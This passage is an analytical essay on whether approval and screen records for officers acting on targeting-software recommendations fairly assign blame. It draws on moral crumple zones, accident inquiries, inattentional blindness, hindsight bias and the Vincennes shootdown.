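A headquarters that kept all four records would still hold more about the approver than about anyone else. Every file contains the approver's name, the time and the approval itself, while the people who bought the software or decided how many targets one officer should handle appear only if a reviewer looks for them. Some critics therefore expect approval records to lead reviewers to blame the approver. Others argue that approvals in fast fighting involve no judgement to record, or that people do their jobs worse when an inquiry may later examine everything they did.

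### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish named the first problem. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In one of her cases, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle on 18 March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. One camera filmed the road and another filmed the driver. Within days both videos were public, and the second showed the driver glancing down into her lap, then gasping. News sites and television channels repeated the clips. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

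Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a preliminary report on the software. The car had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car before it hit her. The report also cited the driver's failure to brake, so she bore some of the blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

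The video was genuine, and a hash would have matched. But it showed only one of the things that had gone wrong, and the public saw it two months before learning about the rest. A recording of Lieutenant Okafor clicking "approve" beside a picture of a house could have the same effect if it came out before anyone asked about the analyst's note.

The way a standard defines failure can also shift blame onto the operator. Elish gives the example of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This one had not malfunctioned in any way the rules recognised, so only the pilots could be faulted. A log built around error codes would shift blame onto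 the detectives Weiss and Duarte in the same way, because their face-matching software worked as designed.

Elish's crumple zones can form unintentionally, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that an organisation may put a person in one on purpose. They list nine reasons why a rule might require a human, such as correcting errors or slowing the machine down. One is to have somebody to hold accountable, and in the most cynical version that person is the "fall guy" for the organisation or the developer. They accept that a human might fairly bear responsibility if he or she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision, but someone who lacks these only absorbs the liability.

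A military example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put a new and error-prone navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control by accident. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version on its destroyers.

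The McCain's screen shows why a display record should include an image of the screen at its actual size. An entry reading "steering station displayed" would be true but would make the helmsmen look careless. The image would let a reviewer see how easy the notice was to miss.

Ben Green, whose work Crootof and colleagues cite, objects to the oversight rules themselves. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight required of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them.

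Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud illustrates the concern about relying on approval records. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the software's accusations were wrong without human review, and 44% were wrong even with it. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud. That was probably an improvement, but a system whose reviewed accusations are wrong nearly half the time has problems that a reviewer's signature doesn't solve. A complete set of signed approvals could even make the system harder to shut down.

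US policymakers still rely on the kind of safeguard Green criticized. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as their default safeguard, both in the White House's national framework and in state bills.

### How a record can clear the approver

These critics make a good case against records that contain only the approver's actions. Their case is weaker against records that also cover what the approver was not shown, and one of Elish's own examples helps explain why.

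The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error, as if it had given no dose, so the technician would deliver another. Six accidents with massive overdoses are known, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software. In the terms of the previous section, the evidence was "displayed wrongly", and the technicians were cleared because it was known what the screen had shown them.

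Elish points out that the technicians also benefited from a delay. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no such delay. Newspapers began blaming them in the second week after the partial meltdown of 1979. The operators had shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank reading from which they had to infer it was misleading. The presidential commission recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

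Evidence that clears an operator can even appear in the official report without changing the verdict most people remember. An inquiry could reduce this risk by waiting for all four records before naming or disciplining an approver. That would have helped Okafor a great deal, because three of the four contain nothing against him and the fourth shows that somebody else had the note.

Approval records could also support Green's argument. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt it. The records could supply some of that evidence for systems already in use. If a headquarters later found that 60 of 1,000 recommendations had been wrong and that its officers had rejected only two of those 60, it could hardly keep calling their approval a safeguard. But someone has to do that count, and the headquarters has little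 reason to do it.

### Approvals too fast to contain a judgement

Of Crootof and colleagues' conditions, time is the first to be lost in war. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article by Michael Carey for the Lieber Institute's law-of-war forum at West Point, calls the requirement that a human approve every attack "effectively dead".

Carey argues that approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Drones have made movement nearly suicidal in a belt that extends about 25 kilometres on each side of the front, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link to the drone, so the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where the link survives, operators report more engagements than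 they can meaningfully review. Carey considers an approval given in seconds a way of "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on speed. She discusses decision-support systems, like the one Hale and Okafor used, which recommend targets but do not fire. She worries that such a system builds a finished target profile from the features it has found relevant, and that the officer receives it without the surrounding facts that would give it meaning, so that approval becomes "nominal input". Civilians who take part in the fighting, for example, lose their legal protection only while they are doing so, and a profile assembled from phone signals and past movements may not reveal what a particular man is doing at a given moment.

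If Villar is right, giving Okafor ten more minutes with his picture and his score of 91 would not have helped much. But she argues from how the software processes data, not from observing officers at work, and she makes an exception for systems that present information and leave the assessment to a human. Many interfaces probably present information and also assess it. Hale's screen had a profile and a warning, and the warning was the kind of context Villar wants officers to have. A display record is also the obvious way to find out which kind of system an officer was using.

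As Carey grants, his objection is stronger in the drone belt than elsewhere. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have a link that nobody can jam. Calmer settings still leave time for deliberate approval, and a strike on a house that staff have been studying for days is closer to those settings than to the drone belt.

For the rest, he would have a human decide earlier. A commander would choose the program, meaning the types of target a drone may attack and how independently it may act. The commander would also divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each and limit autonomy there for a fixed period. A suitably certified drone could attack on its own in a cell with no civilians, but the limit would be lower in a cell with a hospital. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could obey the limits without a communications link. Every boundary would have "an author, a rating, a timestamp,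 and an expiry", and investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly.

This is a sensible proposal, but the note missing from the approval record would now be missing from the map entry. Suppose a commander marks a cell as free of civilians from 06:00 to noon, based on the previous evening's drone pictures. At 05:30 a patrol reports that a family has returned to a farm there, but the report doesn't reach her. A drone kills them at 09:15. The map entry records who drew the boundary and when, which is no more than "approved, 10:42, Officer A" would record if it gave the officer's name. To judge her decision, the reviewer still needs to know what was on her screen at 06:00 and how far the patrol's report had got. Her mistake would also be larger than a mistaken approval of one attack, since the designation covers every attack in the cell for six hours.

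### Evidence about the pace

A record of a seven-second approval can be useful evidence about the person who arranged for approvals to be that quick, even if the approver exercised no judgement.

Suppose five officers work the same three-hour shift and the software sends each of them 360 recommendations. Each officer has an average of 30 seconds per recommendation, including loading time. An inquiry into one bad strike examines only the record for that strike, finds that one of the officers, Lieutenant Hale, approved it in seven seconds with a warning on the screen, and concludes that he was careless.

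A second inquiry opens all 1,800 files from the shift. Each officer typically took seven or eight seconds to approve a recommendation, the queue was never empty, and hardly anyone opened a notes tab. Spending two minutes on each recommendation would have taken 60 officer-hours, or 20 officers instead of five. Whoever set the roster could have calculated this beforehand. Hale may still bear some blame, since he could have slowed down or refused, but the second inquiry makes a finding against his commander that the first could not have made.

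This reply depends on reviewers examining many approvals together, and an inquiry into one strike may have no mandate to do that. Approval times can also mislead. An officer who spends seven seconds on the final click may already have studied the case for an hour, in which case the record should cover that hour. A commander who expects such an analysis could also order everybody to wait 30 seconds before clicking. The recorded times would improve, but officers might not use the extra time to review anything.

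### Pilots and cockpit cameras

Airline pilots have been arguing for 25 years about whether recording people at work does more harm than good. Airliners carry a voice recorder and a flight data recorder, but usually no cockpit camera. The NTSB has recommended crash-protected image recorders since 2000.

Air crash investigators' argument for filming cockpit instruments is similar to the argument for recording what approvers' displays showed. Audio and flight data can leave investigators unsure what the instruments showed and who moved which control. After the Air France crash, French investigators could not establish what speed the right-hand display had shown the pilot who was flying, because the data recorder did not store it. They recommended filming the whole instrument panel, with strict rules on confidentiality.

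The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, opposes cockpit cameras. It considers them an invasion of privacy, fears that recordings will leak or that employers and courts will use them against pilots, and thinks airlines would improve safety more by spending the money on better flight data. US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit voice or video recordings, but it does not bind foreign courts or prevent leaks.

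As of 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration did not require airliners to carry image recorders. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that June revived the dispute over them. According to the preliminary report, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Video of the fuel switches might have shown who, if anyone, moved them.

The comparison with cockpit cameras helps supporters of approval records less than it seems to. Under international rules, the purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, so supporters of cockpit cameras can promise pilots that the recordings are for safety. Nobody can promise Hale and Okafor the same, because the purpose of approval records is to decide who was at fault, which is the misuse of recordings that pilots fear.

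### What record-keeping does to behaviour

Brandes, whose ten questions for decision records appeared in the previous section, cites a survey in which some respondents reportedly said colleagues had adjusted the timing of records, categorised events favourably or falsified entries.

The original study, *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), reports milder findings. The researchers recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants, and kept 100 who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. These 100 came from 21 countries, worked in fields such as commerce and finance, and mostly had five years' experience or less. Two of the researchers, Cobbe and Singh, had helped devise reviewability, so the study was not by opponents of record-keeping.

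| Respondents' answers | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| It did so for the better | 50 |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23 |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation had found problems in its records | 16 |

The list that Brandes summarises covers what people subject to records *may* do. The only concrete account of manipulation came from a respondent who had seen people make mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. The survey gives no rate of falsification. Some of the evasion was fairly innocent, since one respondent put it down to colleagues who weren't good with the technology.

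Other comments were closer to what pilots fear. Respondents described colleagues who became "depressed and less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Respondents also said that employees became more thorough and took documentation more seriously. Office workers reported these effects in their workplaces, and there was no comparison group, so it would be rash to predict from them how officers in a targeting cell would behave.

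Chappidi and colleagues also discuss a case from press reports that may be more relevant than the survey. Some companies began to track office attendance by counting badge taps at the door. Employees responded by "coffee badging", which meant tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then counted only visits of at least two hours.

An approval record could set off the same contest. Once officers learn that inquiries ask who opened the notes tab, they have a reason to open it every time, whether or not they read it. Brandt would then look like a careful approver. The record would still separate officers who could reach the notes from those who could not, because access does not depend on what the officer does, but it would become much worse at finding the careless ones. (Whether a screen record can reveal inattention even when nobody is gaming it is a matter for experiments on attention.)

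### Burden, secrecy and caution

Armed forces have further reasons to object. An officer who must type a justification for each approval has less time to look at the target. A file that shows what was on the screen also shows what the sensors can detect, and may expose an informant or intelligence from another country. An officer who expects an inquiry to examine every click may also pass decisions to superiors or refuse a strike that would have stopped a rocket attack.

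The burden depends mostly on what the officer has to do. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive record-keeping, which runs automatically, from active record-keeping, which requires someone to enter information. Saving the screen and the access settings is passive and takes none of the officer's time. Requiring written reasons is active, and officers are likely to fall back on stock phrases when the queue is long. A force could save everything automatically and ask for written reasons only when an officer overrides a warning, in which case Hale would have written one sentence and Okafor nothing.

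Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the files but a poor reason not to keep them. Armed forces already store secret video and intelligence, and an outsider who holds only a hash learns nothing about the picture. Secrecy does limit who can review the files.

Defensive decisions are the hardest of the three to assess, because the law is meant to encourage some of them. If Hale had hesitated over the yellow banner because he knew a recording existed, the families might be alive. But recording does harm if officers also hesitate over well-founded strikes, or protect themselves by gathering approvals from five colleagues, none of whom looks closely. A force could limit that harm by guaranteeing that an officer who acted reasonably on the evidence available will not be punished for a bad outcome. The guarantee would depend on the approval record, which would be the officer's proof of what evidence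 was available.

A government could also argue that it needs no new records because its forces already investigate suspected violations. States that consider existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons, as Russia has long maintained at the UN talks, have an obvious reason to argue this. But investigators can only examine evidence that somebody kept. If Okafor's headquarters has overwritten the access settings before investigators arrive, they will have to take his word, or his commander's, for what he could see, however many people they interview.

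## Whether a record of the screen shows carelessness

Suppose a perfect recording shows the yellow banner on Lieutenant Hale's screen for all seven seconds before he approves the strike. To call Hale careless, a reviewer must still infer either that he took in what the screen displayed or that a careful officer would have. Both inferences are weaker than they seem to someone watching the recording. Psychologists have tested them, though mostly on radiologists, students and football officials rather than on people choosing targets.

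### A gorilla in the lung scans

People concentrating on one thing often fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes the best-known demonstration, in which viewers counted the passes in a basketball video and many missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. In the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Only four of the radiologists noticed it.

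The experimenters also tracked the radiologists' eyes, and 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Eye tracking adds where a person looked to the record of what was on the screen. But a reviewer who inferred from the tracking data that those 12 had noticed the gorilla would have been wrong about all of them.

Hale might miss a warning about civilians even though it is part of his job, unlike the gorilla, which has nothing to do with lung cancer. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology studies of this kind, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. In the breast mass experiment (Williams and colleagues, 2021), about two-thirds of the radiologists who were searching for lung nodules failed to report the mass. In a second group, told to look for a broad range of abnormalities, only 3% missed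 it.

What people notice therefore depends a great deal on what they were told to look for. If Hale's orders were to confirm that the picture matched the description of a weapons store, he may have been more likely to miss a line about occupants than an officer told to look for any reason not to strike. A reviewer should read those orders before judging him, and if they were too narrow, whoever wrote them shares the blame.

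Experience does not reliably prevent such misses either. The radiologists in Drew's experiment did slightly better than the novices, none of whom saw the gorilla. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, probably because they had learned to ignore whatever does not help with a match. An officer who has seen many routine banners may likewise have learned to ignore banners in general.

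Hale may still have read the banner, since it was relevant and its colour was meant to attract attention. No published study seems to give the rate at which officers miss such warnings. A response from him, such as opening the details behind the banner or asking a colleague about it, would be better evidence that he read it.

### What hospital logs show

Hospitals have long reconstructed which records a professional opened. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all electronic health record systems keep an audit log of who used the system, when, from where, and what they did, including which parts of a patient's record they viewed. Ordinary users can't see the log, but lawyers can use it in malpractice cases.

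*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some real entries for one health worker and one patient. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Time | Action | Seconds until the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14:25 | saved flowsheet data | 35 |
| 2:15:00 | selected the encounters tab | 203 |
| 2:18:23 | selected the other orders tab | 90 |
| 2:19:53 | opened the history | 99 |
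| 2:21:32 | copied flowsheet data forward | 51 |
| 2:22:23 | selected the medications tab | not shown |

The worker may have spent 203 seconds reading about the patient's earlier visits, or may have glanced at the tab and then answered the telephone. The entries do not record whether the worker looked away, and they give the tab's name but not its contents.

Plaintiffs' lawyers value such logs. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole of Audit Trails* (Jacob, 2024) suggests using them to find out how long a radiologist looked at a film, or whether a family doctor looked at laboratory results before marking them normal. Jacob represents patients, so he has an interest in presenting the logs as strong evidence. His second question is easier to answer. If the doctor marked a result normal and the log has no entry for opening it, the doctor probably never looked, unless the result also appeared on a summary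 screen or on paper.

Logs can also clear a doctor. *Hard to Dispute Evidence Shows EPs Were Not Negligent* describes a lawsuit by a man who claimed that no senior emergency doctor had examined him. The senior doctor's note supported his claim, because it resembled the triage nurse's note and was written within minutes of it. But in three other time-stamped entries, the doctor recorded re-examining the man and quoted other things he had said. Those quotations are better evidence than the times alone, much as a commander's "how many?" in a chat is better evidence than "copy".

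In other cases the record is misleading. CRICO's *Delayed Breast Cancer Diagnosis due to Automated EHR Report Error* describes a radiologist whom the software "kicked out" of a mammogram report before she or he had changed the template's default text, which gave a normal result. The report was still a draft, but the system sent the patient and her doctor a letter saying the mammogram was normal. Eighteen months later the patient noticed a lump, and tests revealed stage II breast cancer. A reviewer who saw that the radiologist had opened the report and that a normal result had gone out could easily conclude that the radiologist had judged the scan normal. Targeting software with a default answer could produce a false approval in the same way.

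Access logs are also a poor record of what else was on the screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes an attempt to establish what doctors did after opening an alert. The logs did not keep old versions of a doctor's message list. To work out which messages were waiting when an alert arrived, the researchers had to collect a year of earlier messages and remove those the doctor had already dealt with. A reviewer with only this kind of log for Lieutenant Brandt would know that he left the notes tab closed, but would have to work out what else was on his screen.

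A log of what people opened can even make an approver who was denied access to information look careless. *EHR Issues Arising in ED Malpractice Lawsuits* quotes a patient-safety specialist at a malpractice insurer, who notes that emergency doctors may have no access to test results or X-ray reports from a patient's earlier visits elsewhere. CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* separates user errors from system problems. But the log would have no entry for opening a result whether a doctor could not open it or did not bother to, and Lieutenant Okafor's log would have the same gap.

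### Long enough to read

Dwell time, the time a page or image stays open, is most useful when it is very short. Adults typically read about four words a second, so if the analyst's note had 120 words, it would take about 30 seconds to read. If Brandt had opened the tab for three seconds, he could have read about 12 words, and a reviewer could conclude with some confidence that he did not read the whole note then. But he might have known its contents from an earlier look, or the 12 words might have been enough if they included "two families".

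A long dwell time proves much less. Brandt could have read the note six times in three minutes, or not at all. LawFuel's *Beyond the Hospital* gives the example of a doctor who opens a chart on a hallway workstation without reviewing it. No study seems to have tested how well time on screen predicts whether a clinician took in a result.

Dwell time is least useful for short warnings. "Possible civilian occupants" takes less than a second to read, so Hale had ample time to read it in those seven seconds. But he could also have spent them looking at the picture and the score, without ever looking at the banner.

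Pictures have no word count, so it is difficult to set a minimum time for viewing them. According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin*, there is no standard for how long a radiologist should spend on a study, and no valid evidence that fast readers are reckless or slow ones more careful. Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* reports that researchers at the Universities of Washington and Texas also argue that malpractice cases should not emphasise average reading times.

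A change from someone's normal pace may be more informative. In a small experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at their normal speed, but in 16 of 60 when they had to read about twice as fast. This suggests comparing Hale's pace with his own usual pace. A seven-second approval needs an explanation if he usually spent 40 seconds on a recommendation, but if he always took seven seconds, the roster may be the reason.

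No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that gaze, clicks or time can identify a careless review of AI output in a single case. Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI support. With the AI, the radiologists spent more time on areas that contained lesions, although their overall reading time did not clearly change. Reading time alone would not have shown this difference. These results are also averages over many scans, so they don't show whether a particular review was careless, which an inquiry would have to decide.

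### Judging a screen after the deaths

Suppose the reviewer accepts that Hale never took in the banner. Hale is then at fault only if a careful officer would have. The reviewer has to picture how the screen would have looked to an officer who did not know that the strike would kill two families.

People are bad at this, as three experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) show. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others did so after Fischhoff told them which outcome had "really" happened. He told each group a different outcome, so most of what he told them was false.

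English-speaking students who had not learned the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. Over the whole experiment, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In the second experiment, students knew the outcome and had to answer as if they did not. In the third, they had to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, which is very close to a reviewer's job.

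| Task for students who knew the outcome | Average increase in the probability of that outcome |
|---|---|
| Estimate the chances | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they did not know | 9.2 points |
| Guess what others, who did not know, had answered | 8.7 points |

Trying to ignore the outcome therefore helped very little, and the small reductions were not statistically significant.

The outcome students believed also changed which facts seemed important to them. According to the account, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In the Hebrew-speaking group, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. This effect may be the greater danger in Captain Moreau's case. Before the strike, the washing on the garage roof was one detail among many, but after people have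 died inside, it looks like an obvious sign that someone was living there.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online list of replications, records one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. The failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, both also studied depressive symptoms.

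The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is probably real. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on it and describes it as robust across ages, cultures and fields. A reviewer should expect some bias, but should not treat Fischhoff's 10 points as a fixed correction.

The bias also affects judgements of force. Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022), in *But did they get it "right"?*, showed respondents the same police body-camera video but gave each of them one of four endings. Respondents who learned that the civilian had held a weapon judged the officers' actions more appropriate. A reviewer of strike footage, such as the video of the 2021 Kabul strike, usually knows the outcome before watching.

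### Cancers that were visible in retrospect

Radiologists face a similar problem when they find a cancer and look back at the patient's earlier mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings* reports on a study of 1,083 breast cancers found by screening in the mid-1990s. The researchers had earlier mammograms for 493 of the patients. An expert compared these with the later mammograms and judged that 286 of those patients' cancers, or 58%, were visible in retrospect.

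That expert knew where to look, as did the two radiologists in a study on the website of Stanford Health Care, who re-read earlier mammograms for 172 cancers knowing the diagnosis. In 137 cases (80%), something was visible where the cancer later developed, but the signs were subtle and nonspecific, and most looked normal or benign. The study concluded that some perceptible signs do not justify calling the patient back, in the judgement of these two reviewers and most of the radiologists who read the mammograms blind. Failing to act on such a sign was therefore not necessarily bad practice.

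The washing on Moreau's roof may have been visible in the picture, and it is easy to point to afterwards. But someone reviewing the approval record has to ask whether a careful officer, seeing the washing among everything else, would have stopped the strike or at least opened the history tab.

### Slow motion

A recording adds another difficulty, because reviewers can pause it or slow it down. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, mainly using surveillance video of a real robbery that ended in a fatal shooting. People who watched in slow motion were more likely to think that the gunman had acted intentionally, partly because they felt that he had had more time to act. The effect also appeared with a video of an illegal tackle in American football.

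To estimate the effect on verdicts, the researchers simulated 1,000 juries of 12. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have been unanimously ready to convict after watching at normal speed, and 150 after watching in slow motion. Requiring unanimity magnifies small differences between individual viewers. If jurors decide independently, these figures correspond to about 76% and 85% of viewers being ready to convict, a difference of nine percentage points.

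Telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the bias but did not remove it. Showing the video at both speeds also helped only partly, Samarrai (2016) reports in *Study*, written for the University of Virginia.

Later findings on football are less consistent. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion made referees more likely to choose a harsher punishment. But Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found no general bias when they showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials. The officials judged 54% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that was not significant. Slow motion did make them judge red-card incidents more severely and yellow-card incidents less severely.

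Mather and Breivik point out that the original tackle experiment used one clip and non-experts recruited online. So trained reviewers may be less susceptible, although the referee studies are evidence against this.

None of these studies used screen recordings, so applying them to Hale requires some guesswork. But at quarter speed, Hale's seven seconds become 28, and a reviewer who pauses on the banner can study it for as long as the reviewer likes. Hale could then seem to have ignored something he had plenty of time to consider.

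Football's rule-makers recommend slow-motion replays for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence. An inquiry could likewise pause the recording to establish what was on Hale's screen, then replay it at its original speed to judge what he could have taken in. The test would be fairer if the reviewer also had to deal with the same queue of other targets.

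### Keeping the outcome from the reviewer

Since people cannot ignore an outcome on request, the obvious remedy is not to tell them. In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent six CT studies to radiologists who did not know that one was the subject of a lawsuit, to see whether they would spot what the expert witnesses claimed any competent reader should have seen. The other five scans were unrelated, according to AuntMinnie's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*. The title of that report suggests that the testimony was flawed, but a single lawsuit cannot show how often expert witnesses overstate what was visible.

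The five unrelated scans are essential to the method because an officer who receives only one file from an inquiry will guess that something went terribly wrong. If Hale's recording arrives among five approvals that turned out well, the officer has less reason to search it for a mistake.

When some information can't be kept from reviewers, controlling when they learn it can still help. *Interpreting mammograms* (University of Washington, 1996) describes an experiment in which ten radiologists re-read five mammograms with deliberately false medical histories. On average, the false history led four of the ten to change a previous diagnosis. The researchers advised radiologists to examine the film and form a preliminary view before reading the history.

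Likewise, a reviewer could watch Hale's screen and write down whether they would approve the strike, then see the evidence the organisation held, and only then learn about the families. If the reviewer didn't mention the banner at the first stage but later called it unmissable, the file would show the change.

The direct evidence for this remedy is limited. The mammogram study tested the effect of knowing medical histories rather than outcomes, and Semelka and colleagues compared readings in only one legal case. The stronger argument is that a reviewer who does not know the outcome cannot be biased by it. A court will usually have to know that people died, but it could still commission a report from a panel that has not been told.

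### Giving other officers the same screen

A blind panel would also let an inquiry compare Hale with other approvers. Suppose the inquiry gives 20 trained officers Hale's recommendation in a simulator, mixed in with routine ones and at the pace he had to work. If 18 stop at the banner, Hale will find it hard to claim that a careful officer could have missed it. If 12 approve the strike, his approval is much weaker evidence of personal carelessness. The estimate is rough with so few officers, since 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true approval rate from about 36% to 81%.

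The inquiry should also ask the 12 officers immediately afterwards what they had seen. If they missed the banner, that would suggest a problem with the display or the workload, but if they read it and approved anyway, that would suggest a problem with training or orders.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used a similar method to test doctors' attention to text. They hid an unexpected item in one of four radiology reports, either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A headquarters could likewise plant warnings in training exercises to learn how often its officers miss them, before a missed warning leads to a death.

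The comparison is imperfect because officers in a simulator know they are being tested and may look harder than they would at the end of a long shift. But counting what officers do with the same screen is probably still more reliable than asking them whether Hale was careless, because professionals disagree about one another's mistakes. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings (2012)* reports that earlier studies had found poor agreement among doctors evaluating their peers.

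Common behaviour can also be unreasonable, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would have done with the available information. If 18 of the 20 officers approve the strike, Hale's decision looks ordinary, but his headquarters has trained or rushed its people into ignoring warnings about civilians.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers approval logs and asked them to distinguish careless approvers from those who were denied what they needed to decide properly. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* comes closest with its untried proposal for three expert panels, but that proposal is about how reviewers read different kinds of log.

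A suitable experiment would first produce approvals for which the truth is known. Volunteers would work through recommendations in a simulator. Some recommendations would come with a warning on the screen, others with a warning in a tab or in a database the volunteers could not open, and the rest with no warning. The software would save all four records: the evidence held, what the volunteer could access, what was on the screen and what the volunteer opened. Straight after each approval, before learning the outcome, the volunteers would report what they had noticed. Their answers would be imperfect but much better than a guess made a year later.

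Experienced investigators would then judge these approvals. Some would receive only the system log, some the display record, some the display record and the list of what the volunteer opened, and some all four records. In each group, a third of the investigators would learn that the strike had killed civilians, a third would learn that it had gone well, and a third would learn nothing about the outcome. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design in focus groups, giving doctors the same psychiatric case but varying whether it ended in suicide, homicide or no adverse incident.

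The investigators would have to decide whether each volunteer had the evidence, could have got it, or was denied it, and how much blame the volunteer deserved. If each investigator judged one approval, detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% correct between any two of the 12 groups would take about 82 investigators per group, or nearly 1,000 in all. An experiment that did not vary the outcome would need only about 330.

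Investigators with only the display record should be unable to tell a warning in a closed database from no warning. The experiment would be more informative about how much the other three records help, and whether they still help when investigators know that civilians died. If investigators with all four records still blamed approvers who had been denied access whenever they heard about deaths, better records would not be enough to protect Okafor.

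## What records established in five strike investigations

Real investigators have had to work with whichever of the four records existed. Inquiries into five strikes from 1988 to 2026 give some idea of what each kind of evidence can establish. Targeting software like Hale's and Okafor's played a part only in the last strike, which hit a school in Minab, Iran. In the other four, the approver was whoever gave the order to fire, but reviewers still had to decide whether that person had ignored the evidence or never received it.

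### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending towards his ship.

Several of his crew told the navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, that the aircraft had been descending. But the ship's Aegis combat system had taped its radar data, and according to the tapes the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. It was also transmitting a civilian identification code, although a crewman had reported a military one. Fogarty thought the crewman might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

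Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had several apparently sincere witnesses who reported a descent that never happened. He suggested that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

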